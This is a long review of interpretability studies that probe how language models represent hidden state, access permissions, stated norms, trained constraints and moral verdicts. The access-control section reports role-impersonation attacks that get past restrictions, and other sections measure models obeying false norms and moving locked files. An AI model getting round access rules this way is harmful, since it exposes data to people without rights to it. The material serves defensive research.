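The probe's accuracy also depended on how many uneventful turns had passed since a failed attempt. It recognised "two failures" 82% of the time directly after a failed attempt, 34% after two to four uneventful turns, and 10% after five to eight. For "locked", accuracy rose from 59% to as much as 96% as uneventful turns accumulated. The post interprets this as the model drifting towards the locked state, which has no way out. The sessions themselves may be the cause, because a locked-out user can do little except read. A long run of uneventful turns after a failed login therefore suggests that the account is locked, and a probe could learn this correlation even if the model never counts failures.

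In the last check, the experimenters tested whether the model had kept a wrong count or no count at all. They trained two new probes on separate halves of the training data and compared their answers on the examples the first probe got wrong. If the hidden states encoded a definite but wrong count, both new probes should find it. The new probes agreed only 34% of the time, even though the first probe had been 79–93% confident in its wrong answers. The experimenters concluded that the model doesn't count the failures and that the first probe's answers were guesses. They dropped their plan to use the probe to predict when a model would break the rules.

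This conclusion is sound as a warning against treating a probe's errors as the model's beliefs, but it is less convincing as evidence that the model keeps no count. The comparison uses only cases that the first probe got wrong, which are probably the hardest, and all three probes would miss a count that the model encodes nonlinearly. The low agreement is also hard to reconcile with the drift. If the first probe labels nearly every "two failures" session "locked" after several quiet turns, retrained probes should mostly repeat that mistake.

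### A counter whose rule the model never sees

Allchin asks whether an agent that earns reward in a task has also learned the task's hidden state. Most of the study uses small networks trained from scratch, but in an appendix Allchin repeats the tests on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

In each episode, the model sees a sequence of symbols, some of which it chooses while the rest are random. Every symbol moves a hidden machine to its next state, and the model earns a reward if the machine ends in an accepting state. One machine tracks parity, meaning whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Another reads the sequence as a binary number and tracks the remainder after division by five. A new digit b changes the remainder r as follows:

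new r = (2r + b) mod 5

The digits 1, 0, 1, 1 therefore give the remainders 1, 2, 0, 1. Allchin replaced the digits with arbitrary tokens so that the model couldn't recognise a familiar counter. He also left the rule out of the prompt. The model had to answer with a single token and no written reasoning, and the probe read the hidden state at that token.

Every symbol is always allowed in this task, so the probe's label is the machine's state rather than whether a symbol is allowed. Still, any permission that depends on history requires tracking state in this way.

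With episodes of eight symbols and no further training, the probe on the 3-billion-parameter model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.61 on the five-state machine, compared with 0.20 for guessing. On parity it reached 0.75, compared with 0.50. Both scores are about halfway between guessing and perfect. With 24 symbols, the probe for the five-state machine beat guessing by only 0.09 on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.14 on the larger one.

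Short episodes make the task easier because in the first few steps the most recent symbols are the entire history. If the symbols were random and every step counted equally, a classifier that used only the last three symbols could predict the correct remainder more than half the time. Relying on only recent symbols would also explain why the score falls so much at 24 symbols.

Allchin then fine-tuned the models to predict the true state, using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. On the five-state machine, the model with 3 billion weights covered 53% of the distance from guessing to perfect at eight symbols and 17% at 24. Converted to the same scale, the scores before fine-tuning were about 51% and 11%, so the training helped only a little. A model with 14 billion weights scored about the same (52% and 19%).

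Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final outcome didn't teach the model the five-state machine either. REINFORCE, a simple method, lowered the model's reward below that of random play. With PPO, a stronger method, reward didn't trend upward in any of three runs. After PPO, the probe beat guessing by 0.30 to 0.43, about the same as before.

The results were more dramatic on a seven-state version in which the model chose 80% of the symbols. In five of six runs, the reward briefly came close to the best possible and then fell, in four of them to below that of random play. One of the collapsed models earned 6% of the best possible reward, although the probe still read the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.78. The chess networks and strategic games in the previous section showed similar gaps between what a probe can read and what the model does.

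The brief peaks don't prove that the model had learned to track the state, because a player who remembers only the last few symbols can do almost as well. Allchin calculated the highest reward available to such a player, which he calls a finite-memory ceiling. The ceiling is 71% of the best possible reward for a player who remembers one symbol and 96% for a player who remembers four. The peaks were between 95% and 105%, with values above 100% due to sampling noise.

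Allchin calls the language-model part preliminary and leaves it out of the paper's main claims. Each fine-tuning result comes from a single run, and the parity results at longer lengths were unstable. The models were also poorly suited to testing the study's main question, whether an agent can earn a high reward without representing the state, because wherever they could earn a reward, the probe could already read part of the state before training.

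### Tracked state or recent events

In both experiments, a probe can't succeed by copying the state from the prompt, because the prompt never states it. But neither experiment rules out a probe that relies on a handful of recent events. To separate the two, researchers need pairs of histories that contain the same events and end the same way but lead to different states. The login machine provides such pairs:

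- fail, fail, log in, log out, fail (one failure)
- log in, log out, fail, fail, fail (locked)

Two histories can contain every event equally often and share their last eleven events, the final ten being read requests, even though another login attempt is legal only after the first history. A classifier that counts events, or looks only at the last eleven, can't do better than chance on such pairs, so a probe that distinguishes them must be using the order of earlier events. The probe should also give the same answer for histories that look different but lead to the same state.

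*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) contains the closest existing test with instruction-tuned models. In it, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B manage a small file system. Under the system prompt, they must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. The first message lists which files are locked. Later messages report that a background job has toggled a file's lock, without giving the new state. If a file starts locked and is toggled once, it is now unlocked, so the model is allowed to move it.

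Over ordinary histories, probes on Qwen3-8B identified whether a file was locked with an average balanced accuracy of 0.79, barely above the 0.77 of a classifier based on the words of the prompt. For a sharper comparison, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one file starts out locked. In some pairs the lock never changes, while in others it is toggled once, so the model may now move the file only in the version where it started out locked. The table shows how often each classifier gave the higher "locked" score to the version in which the file is currently locked.

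| | Lock never changed | Lock toggled once |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier (both models) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B probe, layer 8 | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B probe, layer 20 | 85% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B probe, layer 8 | 98% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B probe, layer 24 | 94% | 65% |

A classifier that follows the current lock would score 100% in both columns, and one that follows the initial value would score 100% in the first and 0% in the second. The early-layer probes mostly follow the initial value. The later ones don't, but none of them reliably follows the current lock either. The 65% is the best result at any layer, and it comes from only 65 pairs.

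This result may partly reflect how Mouseli and Moayedi trained the probes. They used ordinary histories, in which most written values are still correct, so a probe could do well by reading the written value. Training on equal numbers of toggled and unchanged locks would be a fairer test of whether the hidden states contain the current value.

Toggles are also particularly hard to track. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by how each event updates the state. Setting a value once is easiest, followed by overwriting it. Updates that depend on the current value, such as adding five to it, are harder, and swapping the values of several variables is harder still. Toggling a lock and updating Allchin's remainder both depend on the current value. The login machine belongs with the overwriting tasks, because its count stops at three and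 a logout wipes it. The frontier models in the benchmark did well on setting and overwriting values but got much worse at the harder updates as sequences grew longer. The small model's failure to count to three is therefore probably specific to that model.

A model might also track the state without updating it event by event. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models trained or fine-tuned to follow sequences of swaps. One of the two methods they learned resembles an associative scan, which combines neighbouring events, then repeatedly combines the results. With this method, the current state may become readable only in later layers. The researchers identified the methods by combining probes with patching, which copies hidden states between two prompts that differ only in the first event.

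Mouseli and Moayedi also measured whether their models obeyed the locks. When Qwen3-8B had to issue a command immediately, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it could reason in text first, the rate was about 2%. In a plain-text format without reasoning, the rate was 27.1% for Qwen3-8B and 32.6% for its base version, with overlapping error margins. Reasoning also reversed the behaviour on toggled locks. Across 122 pairs, Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved the file in 17 cases where it was now locked and 4 where it was now unlocked. With reasoning, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. So the model can often work out the current permission in writing, even though a probe finds little trace of that permission beforehand.

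But few of the violations happened because the model lost track of toggles. Qwen3-8B without reasoning tried to move or delete a locked log file 112 times, and in 106 of those cases the file's last stated value was "locked" and that value was still correct. When asked directly about unchanged locks like these, the model answered almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99).

Patching offers a possible explanation. When the model answered a question about a lock, a logistic probe detected the lock with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. But copying only the probe's direction from a "locked" prompt into an "unlocked" one produced at most 2% of the full effect on the answer. The difference between the average hidden states of the two versions gave a direction that reproduced most of that effect. However, the directions found from the model's answers had almost no effect on whether the model issued the command to move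 the file.

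## Access rights, stated norms and trained constraints

An access right depends on who is asking. For example, a company may want its language model to answer a payroll clerk's request but refuse the same request from an intern. This kind of permission is regulative, since the model can always write the forbidden answer. That avoids a difficulty with games, where an illegal move is also impossible. But someone has to put the permission into words, and a probe may respond to those words instead of the permission.

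### One question, five departments

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for access rights in the hidden states of three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 7B. It uses 11,000 synthetic questions about a company, each with a separate reference answer for HR, finance, legal, sales, and research and development. If someone asks about an office closure, for example, HR might be entitled to hear about severance pay and finance about costs.

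The hidden states at the question's last token formed clusters by department. To find the layers where this was clearest, the researchers added two scores. One is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the department on held-out examples. The other is the silhouette score, which for a single example is:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance to examples from the same department, and b is the distance to examples from other departments. The score is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. The sum peaked in the middle layers, at layers 11–13 in Llama, 16–18 in Gemma and 19–21 in Qwen. The paper shows the values only in a chart. Its abstract calls the clusters "readily separable", but a later section says they are "not strictly linearly separable".

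Zhang and colleagues then used the clusters to control access. They averaged each department's hidden states into an anchor, c. When a question arrives, software that already knows the user's department measures how far the hidden state is from that department's anchor. If it's close, the model answers normally, and if it's very far away, the model refuses. In between, the software steers:

new h = h + 0.6 × (c_own − h) − 0.02 × sum of (c_other − h)

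With four other departments, this keeps only 48% of the question's own hidden state and adds 60% of the anchor. The table shows how often users got past the restrictions by pretending to have another role.

| Successful attacks | No access rules in the prompt | Access rules in the prompt | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 28% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 28% | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 89% | 31% | 8% |

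The first column is a poor baseline because a model can't be expected to follow access rights it hasn't been given. Compared with the second column, the anchors still reduce successful attacks by about two-thirds.

It's less clear that the steering formula is responsible for the protection, much of which may come from the refusals. In a separate test without attacks, the researchers set the pull towards the user's own department to zero, and the score for restricted terms in the answers was 0.013, the same as with the full pull. The paper gives both 0.013 and 0.020 for what appears to be the same default setting, so differences of this size may be noise.

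### The department's name and the right to know

The probe's five labels in this experiment are departments, and none means "allowed". An HR employee's questions about salaries and draft contracts get the same label, even if the employee is allowed an answer only about salaries. The clusters therefore show at most that the model represents who is asking. The software supplies the user's department and selects the anchor, so the successful defence doesn't show that the model works out whether a request is permitted.

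The question is the same for every department, so any difference between the hidden states must come from the text about permissions. If the prompts name the department, a classifier that only checks for the word "finance" would get every example right. Zhang and colleagues report no such baseline and don't show their prompts, so the wording alone could account for all of the clustering. The peak in the middle layers doesn't rule this out, because the model needs several layers to carry information from earlier words to the last token, whether that information is a department's name or a conclusion about access.

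The wording matters all the more because the vocabulary of rules strongly affects models' responses. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to sentences about everyday events that express no duty, such as "I play with the boy's cars". They then asked models whether each sentence was deontic (expressed an obligation).

| Everyday sentences judged deontic | Without the added words | With them | With negated forms ("must not") |
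|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2% | 88% | 92% |

The paper's abstract gives the share as above 90%, but only two of these six models exceed that figure. People also react to the added words, but much less. On a scale with a maximum of 5, "must" raised the average human rating of obligation from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

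Part of the effect comes from the wording of the question. "Deontic" is a technical term, and a sentence with "must" in it is arguably deontic in form, whatever its subject. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence demands compliance in all cases, both GPT-4o models answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. Other models still answered yes more often when the words were there. The words also made little difference when models were asked whether somebody with a family emergency still had to keep a promise to volunteer, which suggests that a keyword can strongly affect how a model classifies a sentence but have much less effect on how it reasons about a case.

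Park and colleagues studied answers, not hidden states, and left out words of permission such as "may". Their result is still a warning for anyone building a probe. If the forbidden examples contain "must not" and the permitted ones contain no such phrase, the probe may learn to detect the language of rules. To prevent this, the same words have to appear in both classes, and some examples should state a permission without any of them. Suppose the request is always that Ana wants to read the payroll file:

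| | Ana is allowed | Ana is not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Ana must check the payroll file. | Ana must stay out of the payroll file. |
| List of readers | The only readers of the payroll file are Ana and Ben. | The only readers of the payroll file are Ben and Carla. |
| List of exceptions | Everyone reads the payroll file except Ben and Carla. | Everyone reads the payroll file except Ana and Ben. |

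"Must" appears on both sides of the first row, so it doesn't reveal the label. The two lists apply the rule-swap design to names. Ana's name means access in one list and no access in the other, so a probe that only checks whether her name appears in the rule can't separate the two cases. The lists also state what happens to people they don't mention. Both columns can include distractors like "Ana must have seen the payroll file", which expresses a guess rather than her access rights. A word-based classifier should still be run on the same examples, because "stay out of" reveals the label in the first row.

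### Following a norm that may be false

Another way to avoid the problem is to choose a label that the prompt's wording doesn't determine. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) did this with social customs in *The Culture Within*. Each of their 9,261 scenarios, from 75 countries, comes with a true norm and a false one. For Indonesia, for example, the true norm is that people don't open gifts immediately on receiving them, and the false one is that they do. The prompt describes a guest handing over a present and includes one of the two norms and a question about what the host should do. It may also name the country.

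The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. These were presumably the instruction-tuned versions, because they received user messages and, for some tasks, system prompts. Given only the country, the models recommended the documented custom in 58%, 63% and 75% of their free-text answers, respectively. When the prompt also included a false norm, the figures fell to 18%, 16% and 43%.

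Arif and colleagues trained linear probes on the last hidden state before the answer to predict whether the model would follow the stated norm. They then tested probes trained on true norms on prompts with false ones, and vice versa, without refitting them. A probe that detects whether the model is about to go along with the prompt should work for both kinds of norm. If the probe instead detects whether the model is about to give the documented custom, its AUROC should drop below 0.5 on the other kind, because following a false norm means contradicting that custom.

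| AUROC for following the stated norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, same kind of norm | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states, true to false | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Hidden states, false to true | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Prompt's words, same kind of norm | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Prompt's words, true to false | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Prompt's words, false to true | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

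The hidden-state probe transfers between kinds of norm, but the word-based probe doesn't. The words help a little within one kind of norm, probably because models get some customs right more often than others and the wording shows which custom it is. When the norm is false, getting the custom right counts as not following the norm, so the same wording leads the probe to the wrong prediction.

This is much better evidence than the department clusters, because a department's name can appear in the prompt, while whether the model will follow the norm depends on an answer it hasn't written yet. The word-based classifier had the same chance to find a shortcut, and the one it found failed in the transfer test.

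Each average in the table covers four transfers, one of which is weak for Llama and Gemma. A probe trained on false norms with no country named, then tested on true norms with the country named, reached only 0.57 for Llama and 0.53 for Gemma, compared with 0.89 for Qwen. The other three transfers from false to true norms average about 0.74 for Llama and 0.78 for Gemma. Both models follow 93–94% of true norms when the prompt names the country, so the probe has to find a few exceptions, which may not resemble the cases it learned from. Arif and colleagues claim a single shared signal without qualification only for Qwen.

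The probe might instead measure how well a norm fits what the model would have said anyway, which would also let it transfer between true and false norms. Models follow a norm more readily if it fits in this way. For countries outside the English-speaking world, and with no country named, they followed 94–97% of the true norms that matched their default answer and 61–67% of those that didn't. The researchers have evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. When they tested a probe for resisting false norms only on scenarios where the model knew the real custom, so that every false norm contradicted its own answer, the AUROC barely changed (0.78 instead of 0.79 for Llama). But a model can know one custom more firmly than another, and the probe could still be detecting that difference.

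### Compliance and whether the rule holds

Following a norm is also different from representing that the norm is in force. The probe reads the hidden state when the model has largely settled on its answer, so it may detect that answer rather than whether the norm is in force.

Experiments that blocked attention to the norm's words support this reading. Arif and colleagues stopped the answer from attending to those words in layers 12–15 of Llama, just before layer 16, where they read the probe. The share of answers that gave the real custom despite a false norm rose from 18% to 47%. Blocking attention in every layer raised it to 58%, about the same as when the prompt stated no norm. The models therefore still had the correct custom available, but the false norm had overridden it. They also incorporated true and false norms at the same layers.

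A separate measurement comes closer to asking whether a rule applies. For each scenario, the researchers computed:

I = h(country and norm) − h(country) − h(norm) + h(neither)

If the model merely stored the country and the norm separately, I would be zero. A nonzero I reflects their combination, just as legality depends on the combination of rule and action. The researchers took the average difference in I between true and false norms as a direction. At the best layer, this direction distinguished true from false norms with an AUROC of 0.69 for Llama, 0.67 for Gemma and 0.85 for Qwen, so the models represent to some extent whether a norm fits the country. In Llama and Gemma, this hardly affected which false norms they rejected, since the same direction predicted rejection with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.73 for Qwen.

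After fine-tuning on examples that correct false norms, the direction separated true from false norms with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, and the models gave the real custom in 85–93% of their answers to false norms, including for countries absent from the training data. Training can therefore largely fix the untuned models' failure to act on the distinction.

Without that training, the apparent source of a norm matters more than its truth. The researchers kept the words of each false norm and changed only its presentation:

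| Answers that give the real custom | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| Norm stated without a source | 18% | 15% | 48% |
| "Someone told me this" | 31% | 45% | 86% |
| Norm placed before the country | 39% | 44% | 81% |
| User adds a doubt | 43% | 60% | 91% |

Access rights have the same weakness, because a permission is valid only if whoever grants it has the authority to do so. "The administrator has given me access" and "I think I have access" may affect a model very differently even when both are false. If an experiment always attributes permissions to the administrator, researchers can't tell whether the probe detects the permission or the mention of an administrator. The prompts should include administrators who refuse access and colleagues who wrongly claim to grant it.

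A signal of compliance can be readable without controlling the answer. In Qwen, one sparse autoencoder feature predicted resistance to false norms with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87. Switching it off left the share of resisting answers at 46%, and switching it on raised the share by about 3 points. The researchers conclude that the decision is spread over many directions by that depth. They don't report steering along the direction of the transferring probe, which may have more influence.

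### A constraint that no prompt states

Training can impose a rule that is not written in the prompt or the training data. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in its recipes. One version learned from the model's own recipes after a program had replaced each banned ingredient, for example butter with olive oil. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every banned ingredient it left out. The ban was not written out in either version's training data. When asked what they would put in a dish, the original model avoided all five ingredients 4% of the time and the trained versions about 90%.

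Agarwal then trained eight probes on the last hidden state of the prompt to predict, for each ingredient, whether the recipe would leave it out. On 100 new dishes, the best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a predictor that ignores the dish and always gives the more common outcome for each ingredient. The difference is 32 of 500 predictions, which probably slightly overstates the probe's advantage, because Agarwal picked the best probe by its accuracy on the same dishes. That probe had a hidden layer, and the best linear probe was right 81.6% of the time.

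Even this small gain may be unrelated to the ban. A recipe can lack soy sauce because the model has learned to avoid it or because the dish doesn't normally contain it. Agarwal points out that a probe could predict the second case by recognising the cuisine. The best probe's gain came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between dishes.

The labels have a more basic problem. They mark garlic as missing from only 19% of the recipes, which can't be right for a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90% of the time. The paper doesn't say which version of the model it probed. If it was the original model, the probe couldn't have found a trained constraint, because that model had none.

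The model's own answers predicted its recipes better than any probe did. When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use, the answers matched its later recipe 87.8% of the time. Agarwal takes this as a sign that the model has access to the constraint when it writes. But listing ingredients for a dish is close to writing the recipe, so a model without any constraint could do equally well, and the result mostly shows that the model is consistent.

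The trained models did much worse when asked to list what they would avoid. On average, they named 0.16 of the five ingredients after imitation and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. The original model named 0.48, presumably by guessing, since it had no ban to report. Adding 20 training examples in which the model describes its ban made no difference.

The trained models also mentioned the ingredients less often when the question was about somebody else. When asked what a professional chef would use, the original model named at least one of the five for 93% of dishes, compared with 36% after imitation and 14% after reinforcement learning. This suggests that the models learned to suppress certain words rather than a rule about which ingredients they themselves may use. Agarwal tried to teach the distinction by rewarding the model for avoiding the ingredients when it answered for itself and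 for including them when it described a chef, but the model then included them almost everywhere.

Agarwal proposes separating the ban from the dish by moving to computer code and banning an outdated library function, because a program can check whether a task calls for that function. Researchers could also run a simpler check on the recipes by training a probe on the original model's hidden states to predict what the trained model will leave out. If this probe did as well as one trained on the trained model's hidden states, the information would be about the dish, since the original model never had the ban.

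## Moral permissibility before and after instruction tuning

When a probe finds a norm in a trained model, the norm may have come from the training or may already have been there. Agarwal's recipe study does not show which, because it did not include a comparison with the original model. For instruction tuning, that comparison is fairly easy because developers often publish a base model together with its tuned version. Most studies that compare the two concern moral questions.

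One view is that instruction tuning creates a model's representations of which actions are acceptable, because developers use it to teach the model what to approve and refuse. The other is that the base model has already learned these distinctions from human writing, and tuning connects them to its answers.

### One event, told two ways

In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue for the second view. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. In one dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his loyalty, and the condemning version describes him as unable to refuse and used by his masters.

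The researchers measured the verdict as the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No" at the end of the prompt. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. They also trained linear probes to distinguish sympathetic from condemning versions, and tested each probe on dilemmas it had not been trained on.

| Gemma 3 4B | Base | Instruction-tuned |
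|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift towards "Yes" in the sympathetic version | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Alignment at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

So the probe works about equally well on both models, but only the tuned model changes its verdict. Alignment is meant to explain the difference. It compares two directions:

framing direction = mean(h, sympathetic) − mean(h, condemning)

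judgment direction = output weights for "Yes" − output weights for "No"

A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its final hidden state and that token's output weights, so moving the final hidden state along the judgment direction makes "Yes" more likely relative to "No". Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the tuned model, it is about 0.3 at layer 25 (an angle of about 72 degrees), while in the base model the directions are nearly perpendicular at every layer.

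The paper highlights that alignment is 8.4 times larger after tuning. That ratio is a bit misleading because the base model's value is only 0.04. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, and dividing by a number so close to that can give almost any ratio. The increase from 0.04 to 0.31 is more informative.

To test for a causal effect in the tuned model, Konrad and colleagues copied the hidden state at the last token from one version of a dilemma into the other. They measured how far this moved the answer:

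recovery = (patched answer − original answer) / (other version's answer − original answer)

At layer 20, copying from the condemning version into the sympathetic one moved the answer 89% of the way, compared with 52% in the other direction. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's general tendency to condemn.

Copying a whole hidden state could transfer a finished verdict, so the more specific interventions are better evidence. One intervention took the four directions along which the two versions differ most, excluded any component along the judgment direction, and removed what was left from the hidden states at layer 20. This reduced the shift in verdict by 82%, compared with at most 23% for four random directions. Another intervention replaced the outputs of ten attention heads (the separate units within a layer's attention part) with their averages. This reduced the shift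 from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads made almost no difference.

The shift appeared in all ten instruction-tuned models tested, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and ranged from 3.6 to 17.8 logits. Alignment doesn't predict the size of the shift well. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest shift, even though its alignment peaked at 0.25.

### Why the base model's verdict didn't move

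The paper says the framing has no causal effect on the base model's judgment, but it reports patching and ablation only for tuned models. Recovery couldn't have been measured in the base model, because the formula divides by the difference between two nearly identical answers. The claim is therefore based on the lack of a shift and the low alignment.

In the tuned model, the framing's alignment with "Yes" and "No" stays below 0.05 until layer 22, yet copying the hidden state at layer 20 moves the answer most of the way. Later layers can evidently turn the framing into a verdict even when it isn't yet aligned with those words. The base model's later layers might do the same, so low alignment is weak evidence against this.

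The shift may also be missing simply because the base model isn't answering the question. Given a story and a question, it might continue with another question. The reported confidence intervals imply that the shift varied by only about 0.6 logits from one dilemma to the next in the base model, compared with almost 14 in the tuned model. The base model's preference between "Yes" and "No" apparently hardly depended on which version of a dilemma it read. Including a few answered questions in the prompt would show whether it can use the format.

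A loading error could also explain the base model's results. According to the paper, the usual way of loading Gemma 3 can silently replace the output weights with random ones, which makes alignment look like noise at every layer, as it does for the base model. Konrad and colleagues say they loaded all their models in a way that avoids this problem, but they don't report a test showing that the base model could answer a simple yes/no question.

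The probe also doesn't quite detect permissibility, because both versions describe the same act and the label marks how it is described. Probe accuracy was at least 85% at every layer of both models, which suggests that much of the label can be predicted from the wording, and the paper reports no input baseline. Still, positive or negative tone alone doesn't explain the effect on verdicts. Positive and negative descriptions of food or weather gave an alignment of only 0.02 at layer 25, and asking the moral question about them didn't raise it.

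### Base models that do judge

Base models can express moral verdicts with a suitable prompt. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) gave seven base models and their tuned versions phrases to complete, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". They scored each phrase by the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral situations, every model, base or tuned, generally scored acceptable scenarios higher than unacceptable ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.73.

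They then looked for the attention heads responsible for the verdict. For each pair of phrases, such as comforting and mocking the child, they copied one head's output from the prompt with the better phrase into the prompt with the worse one and measured how much the verdict changed. The effects were distributed similarly across heads before and after tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. In the four smallest models, the effects were 13% to 48% smaller after tuning. So for these prompts, the mechanism already existed and influenced the answer before tuning.

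This doesn't directly contradict the Gemma result, because Liga and colleagues changed the act, whereas the Gemma study changed only how the text describes it. A base model might judge comforting and mocking differently without being swayed by a sympathetic narrator. Liga and colleagues also gave the tuned models plain text without the usual markers for a user's request, so their comparison may miss changes that appear only when a model answers as an assistant.

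In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) also find moral distinctions before tuning. They compared seven pairs of base and tuned models on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They computed a direction for each concern from short scenarios, then applied it to human-labelled Reddit posts. In all 35 combinations of base model and concern, the direction separated posts about that concern from a baseline of merely conventional norms. The separation was sometimes weak, since the paper reports only that the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.55 in each case.

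Tuning changed these directions differently in different model families. It strengthened the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B but weakened all five in Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers also steered the models along the directions while they answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the ratings rose or fell steadily with the strength of the steering, so these directions can affect the answers of base models too. After tuning, steering had about three and a half times as much effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only a quarter to a half as much in the Qwen models. Tuning therefore seems to weaken the connection between moral representations and answers in Qwen.

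*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an early language model without instruction tuning. It found that the main axis of variation among BERT's representations of actions separated things to do from things not to do. By contrast, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026) argues, based on 23 models, that language models compress distinct moral concepts into similar representations. The disagreement may be partly about degree, because a direction can separate two groups of texts with an AUROC of 0.6 even when the groups mostly overlap.

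### Principles that appear only after tuning

A non-peer-reviewed forum post about constitutional law gives some support to the view that tuning creates normative representations. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how much the decisions in 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases each depended on free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Base and tuned models then read the facts of each case and a question about how the court should rule and which of these principles should guide the ruling. Ridge regression, a linear method for predicting numbers, predicted the ratings from the models' hidden states at the last token.

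For most tuned models, the predictions beat those from randomly shuffled ratings more than 99% of the time, while for base models they didn't do so consistently. The exception was Qwen 2.5 32B, whose base version scored better than its tuned version. That difference may be noise, because the tuned version's result was indistinguishable from noise and the base version didn't consistently beat the shuffled ratings either.

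With 49 cases and thousands of numbers per hidden state, failing to find the principles in a base model is weak evidence that they are absent. The prompt also favours tuned models. At the last token, a tuned model is about to write an answer that names principles, so its hidden state may reflect that answer, while a base model may be about to write something else. Both models could therefore represent the principles, even if they are readable at that token only in the tuned model.

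In another experiment, copying hidden states from the tuned Gemma 2 27B into its base version produced opinions that cited the intended principles, but the same procedure made most of the other base models write incoherent text. Qwen 2.5 7B was again unusual, because the patched base model named the principles in 10 of 12 cases and the tuned model in only 7. Steering was also unreliable. In 25 cases, steering towards a principle added it to the opinion 11 times but made it less prominent 4 times.

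The evidence favours the view that instruction tuning works on distinctions the base model already has. The stronger claim that base models don't use these distinctions looks wrong as a generalization. A fair comparison of base and tuned models would need prompts that both can answer, such as a dozen solved examples followed by a new case.

### Style of reasoning and verdict

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) examines what a tuned model represents when it judges an act. Each question in the dataset appeals either to a rule ("Given the social rule that...") or to the outcomes for those involved, and the benchmark that supplied the scenario labels the act either acceptable or unacceptable. The training set has 180 examples of each of the four combinations.

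Shi trained one linear probe to predict the question's style, which gives a style direction, and another to predict the label, which gives a verdict direction. The table shows how strongly the training examples' positions along these directions correlate with the two properties and with each other.

| Correlation | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style direction with style | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
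| Style direction with label | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Verdict direction with label | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Style direction with verdict direction | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

All three models are instruction-tuned. The near-zero correlations between the style and label probes rule out a single scale of strictness, on which every appeal to a rule would also count towards "unacceptable". But style and label are unrelated in the dataset, so two probes that predict them accurately have to be almost uncorrelated. Accurate probes for any two unrelated properties, such as the length of a question and whether it mentions a child, would give the same result.

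The style probe may also depend on wording. On new examples built from the same templates, it was always right, but so were two classifiers that only counted words. On 32 newly worded questions, the probe got 19 right, the better word-counting classifier got 16, and a hand-written list of keywords got 24. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five. The paper reports that the probe beat word counting by 15.6 percentage points, but that is its lead over the worse classifier, and its lead over the better one is 9.4 points.

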